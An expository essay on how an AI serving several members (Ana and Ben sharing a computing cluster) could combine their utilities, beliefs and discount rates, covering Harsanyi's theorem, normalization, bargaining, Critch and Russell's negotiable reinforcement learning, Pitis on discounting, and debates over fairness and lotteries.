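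Even if we side with Harsanyi against Rawls, the observer has to compare being Ana and getting the week to being Ben and getting it. An observer who thinks it is twice as good to be Ben and get the week should use the doubled scale for Ben, and will give him the week.

### Giving every member the same range

The most mechanical solution is to rescale each member's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, and then add them. Doubling Ben's utilities doesn't change the result, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from axioms.

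Peitler and Schlag start from the impossibility theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in the early 1950s that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They keep strengthened forms of most of these conditions, requiring the committee's ranking to satisfy the expected utility axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. They weaken one of two restrictions on what information the ranking can use. These restrictions are that members' preferences about options outside the menu (the options currently available) don't matter, and that removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the remaining ones compare.

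If we keep the first restriction and weaken the second, the only rule left takes each member's worst and best options from the menu. If we weaken the first instead, the only rule left takes them from all possible options, available or not. In both cases, the weakened restriction still applies to an option if, for each member, some lottery over the other options is just as good.

The proof gets equal weights from a menu where each option is best for one member and worst for everyone else, such as giving the week to Ana or giving it to Ben. The axioms make the committee indifferent between such options, and on 0-to-1 scales only equal weights produce that tie. The full result needs at least $2n + 4$ possible options for $n$ members, which is eight for Ana and Ben. With fewer than five possible options, other rules satisfy the axioms too.

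The choice of range can change a verdict. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist that would charge students $20 and adults $35, or $30 to everyone if the law banned separate prices. The ban raises total consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. But it cuts the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500, while the adults' surplus rises from $61,250 to $80,000. If each person's surplus is instead scaled from 0 for no purchase to 1 for a price equal to the cost of production, the students' score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults' score rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. On this scale, the ban looks harmful if the groups are the same size, but beneficial if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

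The common range assumes that everyone has equally much at stake, and this can go badly wrong. In the kindergarten example, four children would get one extra toy each under x, and a fifth would die. If x and y are the only options on the menu, the menu-based rule gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1, so it selects x. The other version avoids this if, for each of the other children, the possible options include one where that child dies, because one toy is then a tiny part of each child's range.

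Members can also manipulate the range. Suppose Ben gets the AI to consider deleting Ana's files, which is worth −1 to her and 0 to him. Nobody wants the files deleted, but adding the option doubles Ana's range. On her new 0-to-1 scale, getting nothing is 0.5 and getting the week is 1. Giving her the week therefore adds only 0.5 to the total, while giving it to Ben adds 1, so the AI now gives it to Ben.

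Basing the weights on all possible options prevents members from shifting them by changing the menu, but members can then argue about what counts as possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. They recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining and the one based on all possible options for public policy.

A member can also lie about how much they value the options in between. Suppose ties go to Ben. If Ana honestly reports 0.4 for the split, the AI gives Ben the whole week. If she reports 0.7, the split scores 1.1 and she gets half the week.

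### Stakes, bargaining and votes

The obvious remedy for the kindergarten problem is to have someone judge the stakes. An administrator might decide that the week matters twice as much to Ana because her grant is about to expire, and give her a weight of 2. This assumes that people can make such comparisons reliably enough to act on them. Sen was willing to rely on introspection for these comparisons, and one of his characters in an imagined dialogue defends welfare numbers on that basis. Greaves thinks this permits too much, since someone can feel sure of a quantity that has no definite meaning.

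Basing weights on judged stakes also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Ana can say that her career depends on the week, and her choices between lotteries can't disprove this, because they show only how she ranks her own prospects. So the administrator would have to check facts such as when the grant expires.

Bargaining replaces this judgement with what each member could get without an agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the members' gains over that fallback. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. Bargaining can also supply weights, because if the set of attainable utilities is convex, the Nash outcome maximises a weighted sum in which each member's weight is 1 divided by their gain at that outcome.

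Different bargaining rules give different answers, though. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, two people divide one unit of a good. The first person's utility equals her share, and the second's is his share raised to the power 0.4. Both get nothing if they disagree. The resulting utilities are roughly:

| Rule | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal fractions of each person's best possible gain) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
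| Nash | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Menu-based sum on 0-to-1 scales | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Nash's weights here would favour the second person by about 18%. But Peitler and Schlag prove that neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's can come from a committee ranking that satisfies the expected utility axioms. A designer who wants to keep Harsanyi's premises could set the weights once by bargaining and then maximise the sum, but the sum may not preserve what the members agreed.

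For example, if Ana and Ben bargain over chances of getting the week and both have a fallback of 0, Nash's rule gives each of them a 50% chance. If Ben has an outside offer worth 0.4 to him, which lapses if he and Ana reach an agreement, the rule gives him a 70% chance and Ana 30%. Ben therefore has a reason to look for a better fallback, or to pretend to have one. But the weights are equal in both cases, because Ana and Ben gain the same amount over their fallbacks, 0.5 each in the first bargain and 0.3 each in the second. A sum with equal weights is 1 for both lotteries, so it ranks the two agreements equally.

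A committee could instead treat weights as voting shares. If Ana paid for 60% of the cluster, she might get a weight of 0.6 and Ben 0.4. This assumes that payment should determine influence, and it still requires a common scale for their utilities. If Ben's utilities are doubled, his week scores 0.8 against Ana's 0.6, and he wins despite his smaller share. If each person gets one vote instead, Ben can bring onto the committee his assistant, who wants the same job to run. Ben's week then scores 2 and Ana's scores 1.

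A person's share of the weight also isn't the share of the cluster they will get. On the original scales, if the same choice comes up every week and the AI scores each week separately, Ana's 60% of the weight gets her the cluster every time.

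## When members disagree about probabilities or discount the future differently

Harsanyi's theorem requires Ana and Ben to agree on every probability, because its proof compares lotteries that are the same for both of them. If Ana thinks an option gives a 40% chance of the week, Ben must think so too. If they disagree, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can mean rejecting deals that both of them want.

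Suppose splitting the cluster this week is worth 0.6 to each member. Before it allocates the cluster, the AI will find out whether the manufacturer has released a software update. The update makes no difference to either job. Ana gives the release a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.3. They could bet on it, so that Ana gets the whole week if the update is out and Ben gets it otherwise. Ana expects 0.9 from this bet and Ben expects 0.7, so both prefer it to the split.

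An AI with fixed weights and a single probability for the release will never choose the bet. Let the weights add up to 1, and let $p$ be the AI's probability, strictly between 0 and 1. The bet scores $p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B$, which is an average of the two weights, and the split scores 0.6. If neither weight is above 0.6, the bet scores less than the split. If one weight is above 0.6, giving that member the week scores more than the bet.

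*Servant of Many Masters*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, makes the same point with a cake. Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of its colour, but they expect different colours. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20, so each expects 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever is right about the colour. Critch and Russell also consider an AI whose weights leave it exactly indifferent between two allocations. It could let the colour break the tie, but they show that either Alice or Bob would then expect at most 20.

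### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an AI has to do to avoid missing such deals. The AI follows a *policy*, a rule that fixes what it does after each thing it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one member's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each member uses their own probabilities. The AI can also pick between policies at random, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

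$$w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B]$$

for some non-negative starting weights. Here $E_A$ is an average taken with Ana's probabilities and $E_B$ is one taken with Ben's. We can break both averages up by the signal $s$ that the AI receives:

$$\sum_s \big( w_A P_A(s)\, E_A[u_A \mid s] + w_B P_B(s)\, E_B[u_B \mid s] \big)$$

The AI chooses what to do after each signal separately, so it has to maximise each bracket separately. Once it has seen $s$, the weight on Ana's utility is therefore $w_A P_A(s)$, her starting weight multiplied by the probability she gave to what then happened. The same goes for Ben. If they start with equal weights, and we rescale the new ones to add up to 1, the update works out like this:

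| Signal | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | New weights (Ana, Ben) | Who gets the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update released | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75, 0.25 | Ana |
| No update | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125, 0.875 | Ben |

After a release, for example, the ratio of the weights is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or three to one. Whatever happens, one weight ends up above 0.6, so the AI carries out the bet even though no one proposed it.

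The AI also has to use each member's own beliefs to judge what is good for that member. If Ana thinks a new compiler will speed up her job and Ben doubts it, the AI uses Ana's estimate when it scores her job. When the members share all their beliefs, each update multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays the same and Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell) shows that this is the same calculation as ordinary Bayesian updating about a hidden coin. If the coin landed on Ana's side, the world works as she believes and her utilities are the correct ones to serve. If it landed on Ben's, the same is true of his beliefs and utilities. Seeing the release raises the probability of Ana's side from 0.5 to 0.75. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that people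 often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. Still, the coin makes it easier to see that the policy is strange, because it gives Ana more of the cluster for being right about software updates.

### Accepting the bet and resenting the result

Both members have a good reason to agree to this in advance. By their own estimates, one expects 0.9 and the other 0.7, while each would expect only 0.6 from the split. *Servant of Many Masters* adds a strategic reason. Two nations that can't agree on a policy for a joint AI system may each build their own and race each other, leaving less time for safety, so making the joint system more attractive to both could matter a great deal.

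Then the update comes out, and Ben gets nothing when he could have had half the week, though his job is as useful to him as before and his only failing was a bad forecast. Ben's position can get much worse over time. If he and Ana disagree in the same way about three unrelated events and Ana is right each time, her weight is 27 times his, or about 96% of the total. Critch and Russell accept that the gains depend on members upholding the contract after its bets are settled, which is a lot to expect of Ben if he can still switch the AI off or retrain it.

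The result also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana is confident because she has read the manufacturer's announcement, Ben would do better to ask her about it than to bet against her. Critch suggests that one member might give up some weight in return for another's information, but he has no procedure for this.

Ben can also gain by lying about his beliefs. Suppose he claims the release has a probability of 0.8. After a release, the weights are then about 0.53 for Ana and 0.47 for Ben, so the AI splits the week. Without one, they are about 0.33 and 0.67, so Ben gets all of it. He now expects 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88 by his real beliefs, up from 0.7. Ana expects only 0.54, less than she would get from the plain split. Critch lists misreported beliefs among the problems still to solve.

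### Averaging beliefs as well as utilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, question whether a group should follow this kind of agreement. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel, although at most one of these estimates can be right. An unrestricted Pareto condition implies that society should prefer the duel too.

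Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. The two men disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likelier, and the disagreements cancel out. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule for the vote on it, because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin for groups in which the members, and the group itself, each maximise expected utility with probabilities of their own. If the members' beliefs differ, the Pareto principle, which requires the group to respect every unanimous preference, leads to a dictatorship, in which the group adopts one member's preferences. Critch's policy avoids this because its objective,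 unlike the usual kind, gives Ana's week a weight that depends on whether the update is out. The weight is 0.75 if it is and 0.125 if it isn't, even though she values the week equally in both cases.

Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken the Pareto condition, applying Pareto indifference only to options for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. This is enough for Harsanyi's conclusion that the committee's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The committee's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with coefficients that add up to 1. Further conditions can rule out negative coefficients.

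The result for beliefs starts from events that every member gives a probability of one half, such as heads on a fair coin. One option gives Ana the week on heads and leaves the cluster idle on tails, and another does the reverse. Both members are indifferent between these options, so the AI must be too. Because the AI ranks Ana's week above an idle cluster, it can be indifferent only if it also gives heads a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to all events by assuming that events can be divided as finely as we like. The AI's probability for an event is then a linear function of the members' probabilities for it.

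With equal coefficients, the AI assigns the release a probability of 0.6. It scores the bet at 1 (0.6 for Ana plus 0.4 for Ben) and the split at 1.2, so it splits the week even though both members would rather bet. The restricted condition allows this because Ana and Ben disagree about the bet's chances.

Better forecasting still gives a member more influence over the AI's beliefs. If the AI updates its averaged beliefs by Bayes' rule after a release, Ana's beliefs about everything else get a coefficient of 0.75 and Ben's get 0.25. These are the same numbers as under Critch's policy, but here they affect only what the AI expects to happen, and the weights on the members' utilities stay equal.

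The two sets of coefficients don't have to match, so a committee could rely mostly on Ana for forecasts while counting both members' utilities equally. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) adds axioms that determine both sets for committees of three or more. The only rule that satisfies them averages members' beliefs with equal weights and adds up their utilities on 0-to-1 scales, which brings back the drawbacks of giving every member the same range.

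Averaging is also a poor way to combine evidence. If Ana and Ben both started at 50% and each reached 90% through independent evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability of almost 99%, but averaging still gives 90%.

### Which agreements to discount

The case against taking the bet is strong when the split is worth 0.6 to each member. No single probability could make both members prefer the bet, because Ana would need the release to be more than 60% likely and Ben would need it to be less than 40% likely. Brandl makes the same point about his own example, in which people agree for incompatible reasons. The bet is also a sure loss compared with the split, since it produces a total of 1 whatever happens and the split produces 1.2. The duel is similar but worse, with a total of −4 however it ends, compared with 0 for calling it off.

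The objection is much weaker if the split is worth only 0.4, as it originally was. Ana and Ben both prefer the bet to a fair coin toss for the week, again for contradictory reasons, but now choosing the bet loses nothing, because one of them gets the whole week either way. An AI with equal weights and any shared probability is indifferent between the two. Refusing the bet would frustrate both members for no gain, so contradictory beliefs alone don't seem a good enough reason to refuse. Gilboa and colleagues likewise say only that society should not use the gentlemen's unanimity to justify a duel, and leave open whether the duel should take place.

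One could even argue that an AI acting only for Ana and Ben should not overrule them when the total falls, because they are adults who know that they disagree. The argument for letting the AI settle the bet is strongest when members have nothing else to bet with, or no one else to enforce the bet. Usually, though, Ana and Ben can bet money on the update and let the AI split the week, which gives them the gamble they want without wasting the cluster.

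The AI may also know more than either Ana or Ben. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that the bet-settling bargain is then bad for the group, and recommends trying to bring the members' probabilities together. If the AI has good evidence that the update is coming, Ben accepts the bet only because he is mistaken, and the AI could tell him so before he agrees. Pitis also considers judging every member's prospects by the AI's own probabilities. That restores the shared probabilities Harsanyi's theorem assumes, but the AI then serves the preferences Ana and Ben would have if they shared its beliefs, which may differ from the ones they express.

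### Different discount rates

Members can agree on every probability and still disagree about how much the future matters. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding its actions. Designers usually multiply each reward by a *discount factor* for every step of delay, then add up the results. If each step is a week and the factor is 0.9, a reward next week counts 90% as much as the same reward now. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action.

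Pitis proves that no single reward of this kind can serve members whose discount factors may differ. The proof assumes that the members and the AI satisfy the expected utility axioms, that the AI satisfies Pareto indifference, and that every member has some influence. It also assumes that the AI is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that when next week comes, it will still prefer the plan it now prefers for that week.

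To see why, write $V_A$ for the value of a plan to Ana, $R_A$ for her reward this week, $\gamma_A$ for her discount factor and $V_A'$ for the plan's value to her from next week on. Then $V_A = R_A + \gamma_A V_A'$, and likewise for Ben. This week's weighted sum is therefore

$$w_A V_A + w_B V_B = w_A R_A + w_B R_B + w_A \gamma_A V_A' + w_B \gamma_B V_B'$$

In this week's plan, next week's values have weights $w_A\gamma_A$ and $w_B\gamma_B$. If the AI goes back to $w_A$ and $w_B$ next week, its choices will match that plan in every case only if the two pairs of weights have the same ratio, which requires $\gamma_A = \gamma_B$.

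Pitis illustrates the problem with a person who is torn between work and play, but the numbers fit two members just as well. Each week, the AI gives the cluster to one of them. A week is worth 0.5 to Ana, whose discount factor is 0.5, and 0.3 to Ben, whose discount factor is 0.9. With equal weights, the possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Total discounted value |
|---|---|
| Ana every week | 1.00 |
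| Ben every week | 3.00 |
| Ana once, then Ben every week | 3.20 |
| Ana twice, then Ben every week | 3.18 |

The best plan is to give Ana one week and then switch to Ben permanently. But an AI that resets to equal weights in the second week faces the same choice again, so it gives Ana another week. It does this every week and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The remedy is to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every week. Giving Ana the first week raises her utility by 0.5 and lowers Ben's by 0.3, because it delays everything he gets by a week. By the second week the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so another week for Ana counts for 0.25 and the delay to Ben counts for 0.27. The AI now switches as planned. It stores only one extra number per member, but its reward now depends on how much time has passed as well as on the current state.

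Differences in discounting shift the weights much as differences in belief did. In both cases, the AI multiplies a member's weight by the importance that member gave in advance to the situation that has now come about, whether because they thought it likely or because they cared about the future. (Designers might also adjust weights after a lottery to make up for bad luck, but they would do that for fairness.) The resentment is similar too. Ana's weight relative to Ben's falls by almost half every week, so her impatience at the start soon leaves her with almost no influence, even if she would now like the weights reset.

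Pitis thinks this is a serious objection to holding an AI to its first plan for ever, particularly if it serves several generations. His compromise, *historical discounting*, mixes some of the current generation's starting weights back in at every step. He tests it on a version of the work-and-play example in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play. Judged by the person's original preferences, sticking to the first plan is worth 3.200 and starting afresh at each step is worth 2.635. A mix in which the accumulated weights make up 90% is worth 3.105, and the person still plays every ten steps later on. The compromise gives up strict dynamic consistency, but the first generation loses little.

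### Members who cannot decide

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that Ana and Ben can compare any two options. Suppose neither has ever run a job on half a week of cluster time, and each thinks the split could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.7. They can't say whether the split is better or worse than a coin toss for the whole week, which is worth 0.5. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, describe such a member by a set of utility functions. The member finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. A set of utility functions can also describe a member who has made up their mind but whose preferences the designer knows only roughly.

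The theorem still holds in a looser form. The committee also has a set of utility functions. Under semistrong Pareto and a technical condition, each of these is a weighted sum of one function from each member, with no negative weights. Under Pareto indifference alone, a committee function can add one of Ana's functions and subtract another of hers.

The committee may be less decisive than its members. For example, Ana and Ben may know their own utilities but agree only that Ana should have between 40% and 60% of the weight. The AI can still choose a split worth 0.7 to each, because the split scores highest at every weight in that range, but it can't rank Ana's week against Ben's.

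The committee may also be more decisive than its members, which is harder to justify. The AI could settle on 0.4 as the value of the split for both members and toss the coin, although neither has concluded this. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, by Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura, introduces a condition called Pareto\* to prevent this. If no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the committee objective may not rank it at least as good either. Neither Ana nor Ben finds the toss at least as good as the split, since the split might be worth 0.7, and neither finds the split at least as good as the toss, since the split might be worth only 0.4. So the AI has to leave the two unranked. A sensible designer would then have the AI ask the members or let them try half a week.

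Kurata and Nakamura prove that, under Pareto\*, every combination of the members' utility functions must appear as a weighted sum in the committee's set. They assume that all of these functions rank some two outcomes the same way, as they do here with the split and an idle cluster. The AI therefore can't ignore a possibility that every member takes seriously.

Aggregation is harder when members are uncertain about the probabilities themselves. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* describes a 2016 result for members who each have a range of probabilities and prefer an option only if it is better across the whole range. The ordinary Pareto principle then confines the committee's beliefs to the overlap between the ranges of all members with positive weight. If Ana's range for the release is 0.5 to 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3 to 0.7, the AI's probabilities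 must stay between 0.5 and 0.7. If the ranges don't overlap, one of the two members must have zero weight.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses an example of two politicians to show that Pareto\* can cause problems even when members have identical probability ranges. The same happens with the software bet if Ana and Ben both put the probability of a release between 0.3 and 0.9, and the split is again worth 0.6 to each. Neither finds the split at least as good as the bet, Ana because the probability might be 0.9 and Ben because it might be 0.3. Pareto\* then forbids the AI to rank the split at least as high as the bet, even though with equal weights the split scores 1.2 and the bet scores 1 at every probability in the range. The paper solves this by applying Pareto\* only when the members have the same tastes. Ana and Ben each want the week for themselves,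 so the restricted condition doesn't apply to them and the AI can split the week.

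## Diamond's objection: a weighted sum gives no value to a fair chance

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's second premise, that the group should rank lotteries by expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the citizens count equally, Harsanyi's premises make the two policies equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second citizen a "fair shake".

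To apply this to Ana and Ben, we assume for now that one of them must get the whole week.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ana gets the week | Ben gets the week |
| Give Ana the week | Ana gets the week | Ana gets the week |

The following statements can't all be true:

1. Ana getting the week and Ben getting the week are equally good.
2. Tossing the coin is better than giving the week to either of them without a toss.
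3. *State dominance*: if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however the uncertainty resolves, that option is at least as good.

On heads, both rows of the table have the same outcome. On tails, the outcomes differ but are equally good by statement 1. Each row is therefore at least as good as the other whichever way the coin lands, so by state dominance the rows are equally good, which contradicts statement 2. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) lay the example out this way in *Fairness and risk attitudes* and count it among the greatest obstacles to deriving utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice.

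Independence also implies that the committee objective must be indifferent between Ana's week and the coin toss. The objective ranks Ana's week and Ben's week equally, and independence preserves that tie when each is mixed half and half with Ana's week. The first mixture is Ana's week, and the second is the coin toss.

Harsanyi kept statements 1 and 3 and denied statement 2. One can defend this on the grounds that exactly one person gets the week either way. Diamond kept statements 1 and 2 and gave up independence for the group, and with it state dominance. Some philosophers try to keep all three statements by treating winning the week in a fair toss as a different outcome from being handed it. A designer could also deny statement 1 and give Ana a slightly larger weight, which removes the contradiction but hardly helps Ben.

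Diamond can keep both Pareto conditions. Ana would rather have the week for certain and Ben would rather have the toss, so they share no preference for the AI to respect.

### Ties and near ties

With weights that add up to 1, the AI scores the options as follows:

| Weights (Ana, Ben) | Ana's week | Ben's week | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

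With equal weights, the designer can easily fix this by telling the AI to toss a coin whenever the top scores are equal, which doesn't lower the weighted sum. But this rule has no effect in the second row, where the scores differ and the AI gives Ana the week. If the same choice comes up every week, the AI gives her all 52 weeks of the year, for a total score of 26.52. Taking turns would give Ben 26 of those weeks on the cluster and score 26, about 2% less.

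This assumes that the utilities stay the same and add up across weeks. Ben never gets a week if his need is equally great every week. But if his job becomes more urgent while it waits, so that a week is soon worth 1.05 to him, his week scores about 0.515 and the AI gives it to him. A weighted sum can therefore lead to turn-taking without giving any value to fairness.

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice and found the utilitarian approach inadequate. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, discusses Broome's version of the near-tie case. Two equally needy people each have a 50% chance of getting some food. Then one of them becomes very slightly less needy. Broome finds it implausible that this person should now have no chance. He adds that if lotteries were right only for exactly equal claims, the tiniest difference between claims would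 outweigh the fairness of a lottery, and fairness is surely worth more than that. Piller likes this argument but admits that an opponent could call it question-begging.

Statement 2 gives a more formal reason to expect the objection to extend beyond exact ties. It makes the toss *better* than giving Ana the week when the weights are equal. Suppose it is better by 0.02 on the AI's scale. If Ana's weight then rises to 0.51 and the other falls to 0.49, giving Ana the week is worth 0.51, and the toss is still worth 0.52 unless the margin vanishes abruptly when the weights change. A tie-breaking rule has no such margin, so it doesn't capture what Diamond meant.

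### Complaints that need a different remedy

One member ends up with everything under the coin toss too, so if Ben objected to that outcome, his complaint would give the AI no reason to prefer the toss. Adding up the square roots of the members' utilities favours the split, but still scores Ana's week and the toss at 1 each. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the same goes for any theory that first values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines those values, so Diamond's example challenges more than Harsanyi's sum.

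If Ben's complaint is about the weights, the designer can change them. New weights may change who gets the week, but they can't make the toss the best option. A lottery for the week, like the bet on the software update, scores an average of the two weights, which never exceeds the larger weight.

Or Ben might suspect favouritism. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager describe lotteries as "sanitizing" a decision, because they keep bad reasons out of it. Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* adapts one of their examples to show that other procedures can also keep bad reasons out, without giving the candidates equal chances. Someone who doesn't know the candidates' birthdays rolls a 365-sided die to pick a day of the year, and the person with the next birthday wins. If Ana's birthday is a week before Ben's, she wins on 358 of the 365 possible rolls, so Ben has only about a 2%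 chance even though nobody has favoured Ana.

Henning also doubts that a coin toss gives much protection against a biased chooser, since bias would distort the earlier judgement that the claims are equal. A manager who prefers Ana can decide that her project matters more and skip the toss. For institutions that make many such decisions, Henning thinks a quota works at least as well as a coin. Strict alternation, for example, would stop the manager from favouring Ana over the year.

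Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, distinguishes fair outcomes from fair treatment, which he says depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good. For a committee's AI, those are presumably the designers' intentions. But designers can set the weights at 0.51 and 0.49 in good faith and still build a system that never gives Ben a turn.

### What a lost toss gives the loser

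If the AI tosses the coin and Ben loses, he gets nothing, just as he would have if the AI had given Ana the week outright, so it isn't obvious why he should be grateful for the toss.

One answer is that the chance was itself a benefit. Henning argues against this with a choice between two procedures. The AI can toss a fair coin, or it can open an envelope that already contains the winner's name. If Ben thinks the name is equally likely to be his or Ana's, he has no reason to give anything up for the coin toss. If he thinks it is slightly more likely to be his, he should prefer the envelope. But if the coin's chance were an extra good, he should sometimes accept worse odds to have it. Henning calls counting the chance as an extra good double counting, because Ben's expected utility already includes its value to him.

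He makes a similar argument about what happens after the toss. If Ben has lost and the organisers offer to cancel the result and hold a new draw that gives him a lower chance, he should accept. It would be strange for him to refuse on the grounds that cancelling the toss would deprive him of the 50% chance he had.

A lost chance may still count for something, though. Suppose only one person can enter this week's draw against Ana. Ben entered last week and lost, while an equally needy colleague has never had a chance. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, thinks Ben's earlier chance is a reason to favour the colleague now. He argues that if a lottery only expresses respect for people, it is hard to see why past chances should matter. The case suggests that Ben has had some part of what fairness required, though it doesn't show that he is better off for having lost.

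#### Dividing the good into chances

Kornhauser and Sager explain this by treating a lottery as a way of dividing an indivisible good. When two members claim the same week, each gets an equal share, a 50% chance. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders defends the related view that an equal chance is a surrogate for each person's equal claim. The public outcry when Brighton and Hove used lotteries for school places prompted his defense.

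The main problem is that giving Ana and Ben chances of getting the week doesn't allocate the week itself. If they split the cluster time, each has half and nothing is left to allocate. If a coin toss gives them equal chances instead, the whole week still has to be allocated, and one of them gets all of it. Piller therefore calls splitting the chances a division in name only. Henning finds the idea that this divides the good especially odd for goods like a kidney, because nothing "half as good" as a kidney would help a patient.

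#### Broome's theory of claims

Broome explains fairness in terms of claims. A member has a *claim* to the week if the AI's owners owe it to that member, rather than merely having a reason to provide it. Broome gives no complete list of the sources of claims, but they include need, agreements and past work. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends only on how people fare relative to one another. If Ana and Ben have equal claims and both get nothing, the result is perfectly fair. It is also wasteful, but that is a separate objection, because Broome also thinks claims should be satisfied, other things being equal.

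When only one member can have the week, leaving the cluster idle is therefore the fairest option. The coin toss comes second, because it gives the members equal chances but an unequal result. Giving Ana the week outright is the least fair, because both the chances and the result are unequal. The AI should toss the coin rather than leave the cluster idle only if the benefit of using it outweighs the loss of fairness. Usually it does, but Piller describes siblings who would rather cancel a family outing than risk the other winning the choice of where to go. Their complaint about unfairness is valid by Broome's standard.

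The split is also perfectly fair, and unlike the idle cluster, it is worth 0.4 to each member. If it were an option again, an AI that gave fairness enough weight would choose it over the toss, even though both members prefer the toss. Broome's theory can therefore support the toss over Ana's week and still conflict with strong Pareto in other cases.

Broome calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, which Henning takes to mean that the chance stands in for the good. Piller thinks this is a misreading. He interprets Broome as saying that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth anything in itself. This interpretation avoids Henning's argument about double counting. But Piller mostly takes for granted that equal chances are a relevant form of equal treatment, which someone who doubts that they matter will question. The theory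 seems to explain how a concern for fair chances fits with the rest of morality better than it explains why a sceptic should share that concern.

#### Consent

Henning also considers an account based on agreement but rejects it. Suppose two people have equal claims to a car and agree to toss a coin for it. The loser can no longer complain when the winner takes it, because the agreement has changed their claims. On this view, the lottery matters because both parties accepted the gamble.

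In a rescue there is usually no time to ask people whether they accept a lottery, so the account has to rely on whether they *should* accept it. If they should accept it because it is fair, the account presupposes the fairness it was meant to explain. Perhaps they should accept it because they fear worse odds otherwise, but Henning compares such consent to letting someone beat you up because he might do something worse.

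A committee is in a better position, because the designer can ask Ana and Ben. If they actually agreed to toss a coin, that would be a good reason for the AI to toss one, but an agreement to alternate would be an equally good reason to alternate. If the AI already gives Ana the week at 0.51 to 0.49, she has nothing to gain by agreeing to a toss, so consent helps Ben least when he most needs help.

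These arguments don't prove that the toss is worthless, and Henning doesn't claim that they do. He finds lotteries intuitively appealing but distrusts that intuition, partly because people confuse an equal probability with an equal opportunity. He also asks whether we would blame a lifeboat captain who had no coin and just picked someone. That example is less relevant to an AI, which can easily draw a random number. Still, Henning concludes that Harsanyi's indifference may be justified.

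### Unequal claims

Suppose Ana's claim is stronger than Ben's because she did more to set up the cluster. Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker sees no reason to give the second person even one chance in a thousand.

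Piller replies that a weighted lottery can be fair in one way and unfair in another. The members' chances match their claims, but the member with the weaker claim may win. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, a win for Ben would be only slightly unfair to Ana, while reducing his chance from 49% to zero would be a serious loss to him. At 90 to 10, Ben has much less to lose, and a win for him would be very unfair to Ana. Piller concludes that the AI should hold a lottery in the first case and give Ana the week in the second, and he argues that Broome's theory allows this.

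If the weights stand for the strength of the claims, the weighted sum partly captures the difference. At 51 to 49, the weighted lottery scores $0.51^2 + 0.49^2 = 0.5002$, about 0.01 less than giving Ana the week. At 90 to 10, it scores 0.82, which is 0.08 less. But the sum always counts the lottery as a loss, so the judgement that the smaller loss is worth accepting needs a basis other than the sum.

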